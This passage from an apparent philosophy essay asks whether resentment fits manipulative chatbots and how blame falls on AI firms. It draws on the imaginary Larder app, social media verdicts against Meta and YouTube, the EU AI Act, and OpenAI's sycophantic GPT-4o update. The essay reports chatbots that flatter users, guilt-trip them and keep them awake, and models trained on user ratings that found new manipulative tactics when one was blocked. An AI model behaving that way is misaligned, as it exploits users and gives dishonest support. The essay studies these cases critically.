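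Apologies raise the same problem. *beyond bullshit* contrasts a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which accepts responsibility and comes from someone with the standing to accept blame. It argues that chatbots can't make a categorical apology. A chatbot's apology is more detailed than the bank's recording, but the added detail doesn't give the chatbot the standing to accept blame.

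A weaker requirement may be easier to meet. Daniel Tigard, whom Tollon discusses, proposes "technological answerability", a system's ability to recognise and respond to people's demands for answers. A video service could tell a viewer that it recommended a programme because of what she watched last week, or because the studio paid. Tollon warns that a company could use satisfying answers to gloss over what is wrong with its system.

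One possible test is how the chatbot behaves after it apologises. Suppose it stops hinting that it has one more thing to say, but starts telling Priya that it gets lonely at night. It has dropped the tactic she objected to but missed the point of her objection. If it stopped trying to keep her up by any means, and did the same for other users with early mornings, it would at least be behaving like something that understood her. The models that Williams and colleagues trained did the opposite, finding a new tactic when a veto blocked the old one. A system that passed this test would be partly answerable, in that complaining to it would have a point. Whether resentment would also fit depends on whether the system cared about the complaint, which the test can't settle.

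### Resenting the makers

Someone who gets a threatening letter from her landlord resents the landlord, not the letter. Perhaps Priya's anger is similarly directed at the company that built the chatbot, even if she shouts at the screen.

*Rage Against the Machine* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, considers whether anger at apps such as LinkedIn, which the writer finds manipulative, is really anger at their designers. That would not be puzzling, because designers are people. But the writer doubts that the anger is only at the designers, and also doubts that anger at the machine itself is irrational. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) is less sympathetic to anger at machines. It conjectures that people become outraged about biased AI because they treat the systems as "ersatz moral agents".

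Anger can have a fitting target that the angry person hasn't identified. A man who comes home to a broken window may be furious before he knows who broke it. His anger fitted someone all along if a neighbour broke it on purpose, but not if hail did. Likewise, if the company chose the hint because it keeps people up, Priya's resentment fits the people who chose it. If nobody planned the hint, her resentment may still fit those who rewarded longer conversations and never checked how the chatbot was getting them, since carelessness also shows poor quality of will.

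Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that designers should make AI systems prompt emotional reactions that suit the systems' real capacities. They mostly discuss empathy and attachment, but their policy seems to apply to resentment as well. If a chatbot has a name, a face and a habit of apologising, people may direct anger at it that would otherwise go to the company that made it. If the chatbot isn't a fitting object of that anger, this is a design fault that benefits the company.

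### How people divide the blame

Experiments show that many people do blame AI systems, whether or not they should. In a study from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. They judged the AI more harshly than the user on every measure, including blame, causation and how foreseeable the harm was. They mentioned the AI's autonomy in 20% of their explanations.

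The user in the story hadn't asked for anything harmful, so people may have blamed whoever chose the harmful means. The story also didn't mention a developer, so they had no company to blame.

The earlier experiments reviewed in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) have had mixed results. In one, participants assigned fairly similar blame and mental states to a human, a group and a robot run by AI. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when it and the human both made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested.

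Another experiment, which used stories based on real AI failures, bears more directly on whether anger extends to companies. When a story described a moral violation, people thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they didn't think worse of the organisation, the programmers or the users. If that holds for manipulation, blaming a chatbot may do little to make people blame its maker.

De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment is a little more encouraging. Some of the app's manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to hold the company liable, though the hint that caught Priya did not. But legal liability differs from moral blame, since people can think a firm should pay for an accident without resenting the firm. None of these studies shows that the people who blamed an AI system resented it, because someone can give a system a high score for blame without resentment, as an engineer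 might blame a faulty valve.

Jongepier and Klenk observe that a human manipulator would provoke disappointment or anger, but people manipulated online often feel no anger. They tend to feel confused, powerless, indifferent or simply tired ("ah, another scandal"). Jongepier and Klenk connect this with how hard it is to know that manipulation is happening and who is responsible. In *Othello*, Iago's wife Emilia exposes him, but people who spend too long on a video site rarely have anyone to expose the manipulation.

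This observation doesn't come from a survey, and it fits some systems better than others. Their examples include YouTube videos, search results and Candy Crush, none of which talks to its users like a friend. Companion chatbots do, and some of De Freitas and colleagues' participants got angry with theirs. People may feel tired of a feed and angry with a chatbot even when both work in much the same way. If so, their feelings depend more on how a system presents itself than on how it treats them. Fatigue also doesn't show that there is nobody to resent, because people who have given up on getting an answer from a company may stop being angry with it while it still deserves their anger.

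### What a manipulator-centred view loses

If resentment doesn't fit the chatbot, a manipulator-centred view implies that it didn't wrong Priya in the way her flatmate would have. She still lost sleep and did badly in her exam, but those harms belong to a target-centred explanation. If she feels insulted by the chatbot, the view implies that she is mistaken, unless the insult can be traced to someone at the company who showed her too little regard.

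The view also loses some of its practical use. Resentment between people often leads to a complaint, an apology and a change in behaviour, because the other person cares what we think of him. With a system that cares about nothing, we have to rely on the objective attitude. Priya can manage the chatbot by changing its settings or deleting it, much as Strawson says we manage people we can't reason with. This is harder than it sounds when the chatbot tells her that it missed her, because such messages encourage her to treat it as someone she could quarrel with.

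If functional regard is enough for some kinds of blame, the loss is smaller. We could then disapprove of a system that singles out vulnerable people and call it ruthless in the literal sense. This seems reasonable for the models that Williams and colleagues trained, but the case for resenting them is much weaker.

We should probably give the same answer about gratitude as about resentment, since Strawson treats both as responses to another's will. Many people would laugh at Priya for resenting her chatbot but find it natural that she thanked it the week before for being kind about her exam.

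## Vice in firms that maximize engagement

Priya's anger might be more fitting if directed at the company that made her chatbot than at the chatbot itself. But suppose she met everyone who works there and found them considerate, and learned that none of them had ever meant to keep anyone awake. She might decide that nobody had shown her ill will, or that the company has a character of its own that is worse than its staff's.

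### How a company can build in indifference

The managers of Larder, an imaginary recipe app, want to know whether it helps people cook, but finding out would take months, so they count how many people open the app each day. When a designer writes a new notification, Larder sends it to half its users and an old one to the rest. If the new one gets more people to open the app, Larder keeps it and the designer earns a bonus.

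Some notifications give people information, such as that leeks are in season. Others only tease them ("Someone has been looking at your lasagne"). Suppose the designers write 100 of each in the first year, and 10 of the informative ones and 30 of the teasing ones beat the old message. Larder keeps those 40. The next year the designers copy what worked, so they write 50 informative notifications and 150 teasing ones. At the same success rates, Larder keeps 5 and 45. The ratio of teasing to informative notifications among those it keeps has risen from 3:1 to 9:1, and after a third year it will be 27:1. This can happen even if every designer would rather write informative notifications.

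Nobody has to ask whether a notification gives people a reason to open the app. The designer wonders whether it will win, the analyst checks that the difference isn't due to chance, and the manager looks at the daily figure. Larder keeps even the message about leeks only because it won, so on Klenk's definition Larder is indifferent to reasons when it sends that message too.

Larder could hire an editor to reject uninformative notifications, but she would make a difference only if she could reject ones that would increase engagement. If the managers overruled her whenever the numbers looked good, Larder would be as indifferent as before.

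On Klenk's definition, the manager who picks the winning notifications is a manipulator, because she chooses them only for their effect. So it is hard to find a company that manipulates people when none of its employees do. But it would be harsh to call the manager a manipulative person because of how she chooses notifications, since she may be entirely straightforward with her family and colleagues. If anything here has a settled manipulative trait, it seems to be Larder.

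### When a trait belongs to the company

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can be a moral person. He pointed out that corporations have an internal decision structure, with a chart of who answers to whom and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's. French thinks that when employees decide something through this structure and in line with company policy, the company acts for its own reasons.

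Critics object that people often don't follow the official structure when they make decisions. Cooks may come first in Larder's handbook, but a designer who wants a bonus soon learns that they don't in practice. This seems to be a reason to look for a company's policy in what it rewards, rather than to give up French's idea.

Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more precise argument that a group's views can differ from its members' views. Suppose three managers at Larder are considering a late-evening notification. They agree that Larder should send it if it is useful and won't disturb people's sleep.

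| | Is it useful? | Is it harmless to sleep? | Should Larder send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on the first two questions and act on the answers, Larder sends the notification, although two of the three think it shouldn't. Larder's official reason is that the notification is useful and harmless, but only Amir believes both. List and Pettit hold that a group can be an agent if it is organised so that it forms consistent views and acts on them, even though it consists only of its members and the way they are organised.

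That would give Larder beliefs and aims, but a vice requires more. Miranda Fricker's *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (2009) describes the committee of an amateur dramatics society. Its members might privately be glad to see the society fold, since it takes up all the parking places on Thursday evenings. But as committee members, they are committed to working wholeheartedly for its survival, and they could fairly rebuke anyone who didn't. Fricker thinks a group has a virtue if its members jointly commit themselves to a good motive and the group reliably achieves what the motive aims at. The same account covers vices if the motive is bad. It fits Larder's manager well, since members needn't have the motive in private life.

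Fricker doesn't count every lasting feature of a group as a virtue or vice. In a debating society full of bigots, opposed prejudices might cancel out, so that the debates are neutral overall. Because this neutrality is an accident, the society has only a "shadow" version of fair-mindedness and deserves no praise for it.

In its first year, Larder's teasing is much like this, because it is a by-product of a test that nobody has thought much about. Suppose in the third year an analyst shows the managers that nearly all the notifications now tease people, and most people who open them close the app within seconds. The managers thank her and keep counting daily users. After that, the teasing is no longer an accident, because the staff know what they are going along with, and a designer who stopped writing teasers would have to explain herself.

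Fricker's later account weakens the objection that the staff have committed themselves to a number, not to indifference. On this account, as Kidd (2021) explains in *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions*, an institution has an ethos, a fairly stable set of collective motives and values that plays the role of a person's character. People can commit themselves to an ethos just by going along with it, perhaps because of incentives. The account concerns vices to do with knowledge, which include culpable lapses in an institution's motives or in how it carries them out.

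Kidd contrasts two government departments that keep publishing inaccurate information, one because its systems are outdated and the other because it wants to hide embarrassing facts. Larder falls between them, since it doesn't want to mislead anyone but can no longer blame its systems. In another paper, *From vice epistemology to critical character epistemology* (2021), Kidd discusses the view that some vices consist in the absence of a good motive, such as concern for the truth. On such a view, Larder has a vice if it ought to care whether people see reasons and culpably doesn't. Neither Klenk's definition nor an account of group character settles whether a recipe app ought to care about this.

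### The case that only people have vices

Sceptics think companies have intentions and vices only as a figure of speech. John Danley replied to French that only beings with certain physical and mental properties can intend anything, so the individuals in a corporation are ultimately responsible for what it does. Vices seem even harder to attribute to a company than intentions. Aristotle's test of character is whether someone enjoys an act or finds it painful, and Larder feels neither pleasure nor pain.

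Blaming Larder also raises a practical worry, because the manager who thanked the analyst and changed nothing may then feel that the fault isn't hers. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that efforts to make companies socially responsible have achieved little because they treat companies as moral agents, and that social responsibility might do better as a political goal. On this view, Larder's users would achieve little by appealing to its conscience and should campaign for rules instead.

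A defender of corporate vice can reply that the firm's trait outlasts the people who work there. If Larder replaced its whole staff over five years but kept the daily count and the bonuses, it would go on sending teasing notifications, and no particular manager's character would explain why. A sceptic might answer that a staircase has no vices, yet a badly built one keeps tripping people whoever owns the building.

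Larder differs in that its managers can notice what it is doing and change it. But this means the sceptic is partly right. On Fricker's account, at least, a company becomes culpably indifferent only when some of its people know enough to object and go along anyway, so they share the fault. Each person's share can still be small, and thirty people who each let one thing pass may produce a result much worse than any of them would have chosen.

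### Evidence from social media companies

In remarks from 2017 that Klenk quotes, Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said the aim of such applications was to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible. He said likes and comments gave users "a little dopamine hit" that led them to post more, and he called this "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology".

This is striking, but it is one man's recollection of the company's early days. Parker also says that people at the company knew what they were doing, so his account isn't an example of a vice that no employee shares. Klenk adds that such intentions are only tenuously connected to the effect on any particular user, which is one reason he prefers to ask what a design's function is.

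Lawsuits have produced more recent evidence. In 2023 a young woman known in court as K.G.M. sued over the design of platforms including Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube. She said that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications had made her use them compulsively since she was six, and that this had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers presented internal documents in which executives discussed the addictive effects of their products on children, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube* (2026). *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, published by her own lawyers at the Lanier Law Firm, describes documents showing that Meta estimated it had more than 4 million Instagram users under 13 in 2015, or about 30% of all American children aged 10 to 12.

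In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. The Daily Journal reported that the jurors split 10–2 on negligence.

Two of the jury's findings concern the companies' state of mind. According to MLex, a legal news service, the jury found that the companies knew or should reasonably have known that their design was dangerous to minors, and failed to warn adequately of the danger. "Knew or should have known" covers both the alarm salesman who knows he frightens people and the beginner who hasn't noticed that he does, so we can't tell from this finding which of them the companies resemble.

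The jury's more serious finding, recorded on the *Verdict Form*, was that there was clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". In California, despicable conduct with a conscious disregard for other people's safety counts as malice, even without a wish to hurt anyone. In June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s side, quotes her as finding substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users".

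This resembles the negative half of Baron's account of manipulation, the lack of concern for the other person. But disregarding people's safety isn't the same as disregarding whether they see reasons. A firm that knowingly sells ladders with weak rungs disregards its customers' safety without manipulating anyone. To conclude from the verdict that users were manipulated, we have to add a claim about how the features work. That seems easy for autoplay, which keeps people watching without giving them any reason to watch the next video, but the jury didn't have to decide it.

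The verdict also does not show that a company can have a vice when none of its people are at fault. Under California law, a company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified the malicious conduct. The finding of malice therefore implies that somebody senior was at fault, as well as the company.

The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people and say they have taken steps to make the platforms safe, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). At the trial, their lawyers also argued that K.G.M.'s problems began before she used the platforms, as iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like* reports. If that were true, it would be a good answer to her claim for damages, but it wouldn't be much evidence about the companies' character, because a company can be indifferent to people it doesn't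 harm.

They also invoked Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl rejected this defence because the law doesn't address a company's own design choices, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube is appealing too.

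No second jury in Los Angeles has reached a verdict. Jury selection for a trial involving two more teenagers began in late October. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with one just before the trial and, two days into it, with the other. Snap, which owns Snapchat, was the only defendant left, and it settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Thousands of other lawsuits are pending. The settlements are poor evidence about character, since a company may pay to avoid a trial whether or not it is at fault.

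Meta's settlement with nearly every American state is more informative, because it changes how the company works. The states had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. In August 2026, a week into a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Other reports give a maximum of $18 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which needed a court's approval. Under them, users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, will no longer see how many likes a post has, and can choose a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

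These terms restrict what Meta may do to raise engagement, much as Larder's editor would if nobody could overrule her. But Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified for the trial, told the Associated Press that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm" (Newsday, 2026). If he is right, Meta still controls what the new procedure is supposed to check.

About $5 billion of the money depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and also make a payment. Meta says it wants the whole industry to change, and some of the measures, such as the overnight block, would probably work better if teenagers couldn't switch to another app. Competition may also partly excuse a company, as a lack of other options does on Baron's account. A small app might go out of business if it gave up notifications while its competitors kept them. It is hard to say the same of Meta, whose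 revenue in 2025 was $201 billion.

Taken together, this is fairly good evidence that Meta kept disregarding a danger to children after people there knew about it, and the evidence about YouTube suggests the same of that company. It supports a charge of callousness more directly than one of manipulativeness. Even Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), which warns against celebrating the verdicts, says that Meta has spent years putting growth metrics ahead of users' safety.

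### AI assistants sold by subscription or advertising

Firms that sell AI assistants may not want people to use the assistants for longer. Suppose a subscriber pays £20 a month and each answer costs the firm 2p to produce. If she sends 300 messages, the firm has £14 left, and if she sends 900, it has £2. Now suppose she pays nothing but sees advertisements that bring in 3p per message. After costs, the firm makes £3 from 300 messages and £9 from 900. So the firm has a reason to keep her talking if it relies on advertisements, but to answer her question and let her go if she pays a subscription.

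But a firm that relies on subscriptions still needs people to renew them. If it tests different versions of its assistant and keeps whichever gets the most renewals, it is doing what Larder does, but with a different metric. Useful answers will raise renewals, but so may flattery, or an assistant that sounds hurt when a lonely user mentions cancelling. The companion apps in which Rauh and colleagues found dark patterns sell subscriptions. Charging users weakens one bad incentive, but it doesn't add the missing step.

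Advertising creates a further problem, because the firm can be indifferent to whether people have reason to buy what is advertised, as well as to whether they have reason to keep using its product. An assistant that recommends a mattress because the maker paid for it may give good reasons for buying that mattress. The user will find it harder to learn whether the assistant would have given equally good reasons for a cheaper one.

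Training makes indifference easier to overlook. At Larder, a designer had to write each teaser and could have refused. When a model is trained on users' approval, as Williams and colleagues' models were, nobody has to write or even read the answers that the training reinforces. The metric then shapes how the assistant talks as well as which message the company sends.

Several AI developers, by contrast, have written standards against manipulation, which at least give someone an occasion to ask the question that nobody asks at Larder. As with French's charts, we need to know whether companies ever follow the standards when engagement figures favor doing otherwise. Something outweighed those figures when OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o, but a single withdrawal after release is little evidence of a lasting disposition. Better evidence would be a company repeatedly holding back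 popular versions because they failed a test for manipulation. Outsiders seldom see records of such decisions, and in K.G.M.'s case it took a lawsuit to put Meta's and YouTube's internal documents in front of a jury.

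## How blame falls on developers and deployers

Larder's managers could see that their notifications were teasing people. It is harder to know whom to blame when a system learns to manipulate people in a way none of its makers chose or expected.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that in some cases we can't fairly hold anybody responsible. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With most products, control passes to the user along with the instructions. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

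Machines that keep learning after they're sold don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works rather than a programmer's mistake. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Matthias thinks the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the lift's behaviour. He compares such cases with accidents that are nobody's fault, whose costs society spreads through taxes and insurance.

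One reply is that there is no gap, because people chose what the machine should aim at, what it should learn from and when to release it. The pet's designers may not have foreseen the gallop, but they knew the pet would run around in homes with children, and they could have limited its speed. Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, since it doesn't make the manufacturer responsible for what the lift did that day, but responsibility for the sale may be enough to justify blame.

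Matthias also argues that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. That conclusion seems wrong. We blame a drunk driver because he knew the risk, even if he didn't know whom he would hit or whether he would hit anyone. Similarly, we can blame a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval if it could have known that the chatbot would probably mislead some users, even if it didn't know which ones.

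Chatbots also differ from the lift because developers usually finish most of the training before release, so they can test more or less the same model that people will use. But they can't test everything that millions of people might say to it. If a company carefully ran all the sensible tests and its chatbot still manipulated someone in a way that nobody had reason to expect, there would be a real gap in responsibility. Such cases should become rarer as researchers publish what they find. Since Williams and colleagues' experiments in 2024, a developer that trains a model on users' ratings can hardly say that nobody could have expected it to learn to manipulate users.

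### Blaming the machine's manipulation on its designers

Someone who wants to keep the manipulator-centred view could look for the fault in the designers. On this proposal, a system is manipulative if it influences people as a manipulator would, and does so because its designers took too little care to prevent it. The designers' carelessness takes the place of a manipulator's attitude, so the machine doesn't need an attitude of its own.

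In an example from Klenk that fits the proposal well, a website owner who wants to raise sales switches on software that runs tests like Larder's and automatically adopts the winner. He may end up with a manipulative design that he never intended. Klenk thinks we can say that he acted manipulatively, because he was indifferent to how the page influenced people. Klenk also points out that a system may become manipulative only after release, as when a Microsoft chatbot went wrong by learning from its users. So taking care includes watching what a system does once people are using it.

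But suppose two companies release identical chatbots that keep people up at night by hinting that they have one more thing to say. The first company spent a year testing for this behaviour and missed it, while the second never looked. On the proposal, only the second chatbot is manipulative, although Priya would get the same message from either and lose the same amount of sleep. That makes a fault in the chatbot depend on a fault in the company, as if a bridge were unsafe only when its engineer was lazy.

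The more natural view is that the chatbots are equally manipulative, or equally manipulation-like, and that only the second company is culpable. The designers' carelessness then explains whom to blame, but not what makes the system manipulative. Defenders of the manipulator-centred view can still say that the second company wronged Priya by neglecting her interests. But a landlord who neglects a loose roof does the same kind of wrong, and these defenders set out to explain a wrong that only manipulators do.

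### Dividing responsibility

The company that develops an AI system is often not the one that deploys it. Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a chain of gyms, which uses it to answer members who want to cancel. The chatbot tells one member, Owen, that his trainer will be heartbroken if he leaves, and he keeps paying for another year. How much we should blame each company depends on what it intended, knew, could have foreseen and could have changed.

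| | Developer | Gym chain | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | To sell a useful model | To lose fewer members | To cancel |
| Knew | That the model sometimes used guilt in tests when it had a sales target | That it had told the chatbot to keep as many members as possible | That he was talking to a chatbot |
| Could have foreseen | That some businesses would give the model such a target | That the chatbot might put pressure on people | Very little |
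| Could have changed | The training, and the warnings to customers | The instructions, or the whole way of cancelling | Only his own reply |

As the table stands, both companies are to blame. The gym chain gave the chatbot a reason to press people and could have found out the result by reading a few conversations. The developer is to blame if it didn't mention its test results. If it had warned the chain clearly, most of its share of the blame would disappear. If the chain had told the chatbot to make people feel guilty, it would be manipulating them through the chatbot, like the salesman who frightens the widow on purpose.

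The shares of blame needn't add up to a fixed total. The developer is no less careless because the gym chain was careless too, just as a man who leaves a gate open isn't partly excused because someone else also left it open.

Users can also be to blame. If Owen gets a chatbot to write a message that will make his sister feel guilty about missing his birthday, he is the manipulator, even if the developer should have made this harder. But blaming users for the ratings they give would be unfair. A man who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may help train the next model to flatter people, but he has no way of knowing this, and his rating hardly matters by itself.

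### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is a useful test because the company explained in some detail how it came to release it. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so no other company shares the blame. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began to reach ChatGPT's users on Thursday 24 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the rollback took about a day.

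Nobody seems to have intended this, since OpenAI's published standard for its models discouraged flattery. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and calls the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The longer account adds that several changes may have caused the problem together, although each had looked like an improvement. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

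OpenAI looks worse when judged by what it knew before the release. The results of its automated tests were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery as such. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, yet none of the tests required before release measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, which it now describes as the wrong call. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was to put the automated tests and user trials ahead of the testers' judgement.

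OpenAI could have foreseen the problem. It accepts that users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, and Williams and colleagues had published their results some months earlier. It could also have prevented the problem by waiting, since the older model was still available and nobody urgently needed a new one.

In criminal law terms, this looks like negligence, and perhaps a little worse. It would be recklessness if the people who approved the release had connected the testers' unease with the risk of flattery and gone ahead anyway, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that they did. The company also rewarded the model for being correct and safe, so it wasn't simply indifferent to whether the model's answers gave people good reasons. But it followed users' preferences when they conflicted with its testers' judgement.

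We have only OpenAI's word for most of this, and it had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake. However, the admissions about the testers and the missing test make the company look worse, so they are probably true. OpenAI also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a company with that many users ought to take more care than one with a few thousand.

### The European Union's ban

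Lawmakers also have to decide which mental states to require. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This must also cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

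"Purposefully" suggests that someone must intend to manipulate, but "or the effect" suggests that no intent is needed. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) discussed a draft with the same wording and proposed looking for the purpose in the AI system. They used Carroll and colleagues' notion of intent, which doesn't require a mind, to distinguish a systematic pattern of manipulation from a fluke.

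The European Commission took a broadly similar view in its non-binding guidelines of February 2025. It counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or "objectively" aims to. No human has to intend this. A system may have learned to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because manipulation led to better ratings. The Commission adds that a company's intention to distort people's behaviour is sufficient, but not necessary, to meet the condition about objective or effect.

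However, the Commission doesn't count a system as using purposefully manipulative techniques if its manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the company behind it took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. So a chatbot could fall under the ban while an identical one didn't, because only the second one's company took such precautions. This would be a strange result for a theory of manipulation, but it is sensible in a law, which has to guide what companies do.

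The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise too hard, without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some of them to follow this advice and suffer, say, a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, the ban applies whatever the provider intended. But a provider isn't responsible for effects it couldn't foresee or control, such as depression caused by something else in a user's life.

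The guidelines divide duties by role much as the gym example suggests. Providers, the Act's term for developers and others who put a system on the market, must build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. Deployers must not use a system in a prohibited way or bypass its safeguards. The ban would probably not help Owen, though, because a year of gym fees is unlikely to count as significant harm. Much of what GPT-4o did in April 2025 might fall outside the ban for the same reason, although the ban might cover urging a person in a crisis to act on impulse.

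In July 2026 the EU amended the Act but left this ban as it was. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), these bans apply from 2 December 2026. They set different mental standards for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly can do so without significant modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose.

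Treating manipulation in the same way would be too lenient on deployers. Someone who asks for an intimate image knows what he is asking for, but the gym chain never asked its chatbot to make people feel guilty. Under such a rule, the chain could avoid liability by not reading the conversations.

A company that breaks the manipulation ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Separately, the Commission is concerned about the most powerful general models. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor AI companies and lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that AI poses.

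### American law and the chatbot lawsuits

The United States has no general ban on manipulation by AI systems, so people who object to it mostly rely on older laws. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, even if nobody meant to mislead them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither test depends on the company's attitude. Knowledge matters more for penalties, since a company that breaks one of the Federal Trade Commission's rules on such practices generally faces fines only if it knew or should have known it was doing so.

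A companion app that tells a user "I need you!" may be making a deceptive claim. A hint that there is one more thing to come is harder to challenge, because it needn't be false. Regulators might call the hint unfair, but they would have to show that the time users lose is a substantial injury, perhaps by adding up small losses over many users.

Under product liability law, if a product leaves the factory with a fault that isn't part of its design and injures someone, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. If the design itself is at fault, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to asking whether the designer was negligent. Chatbots mainly raise questions about design faults, since every user gets much the same model.

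In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury in her case will decide what either company knew.

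The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. Their case concerns GPT-4o in general, not the update that OpenAI withdrew. They alleged defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In October they also accused OpenAI of intentional misconduct, alleging that it had weakened the model's safeguards. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and has argued that he broke its terms of use.

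The parents can show that the design was defective without proving intentional misconduct. Proving it could lead to punitive damages, however, as a finding of malice did in the social media trial in Los Angeles. In its defence, OpenAI places some of the responsibility on the user. That can be fair when an adult deliberately gets round a safeguard, but a 16-year-old in distress can foresee and change much less than the company can.

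### Three objections to blaming the companies

We should judge a company by what it knew, or could easily have found out, before it released a model. After the event, a tester's remark that the model felt slightly off looks like a clear warning, but testers may say something similar about many models that turn out to be fine. By this standard, some companies deserve no blame for a harmful model, but OpenAI is still at fault for having no test for flattery, because it already knew about the risk. A company that never tests for manipulation is also at fault, even if its chatbot happens to behave well. It was as careless as a company whose chatbot kept people up all night, though it owes nobody compensation.

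Another objection is that strict liability abandons the manipulator-centred view, since it makes a company pay whether or not its attitude was bad. The objection is right about compensation. If Priya only wants to recover the cost of resitting her exam, she doesn't have to show that anyone had a vice. Similarly, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite he could not have prevented, because it would be worse to leave the cost with the person who was bitten. We could make AI companies pay for harmful manipulation on similar grounds, which would also deal with the costs in Matthias's gap. But attitudes would still matter in deciding whether to punish a company as well.

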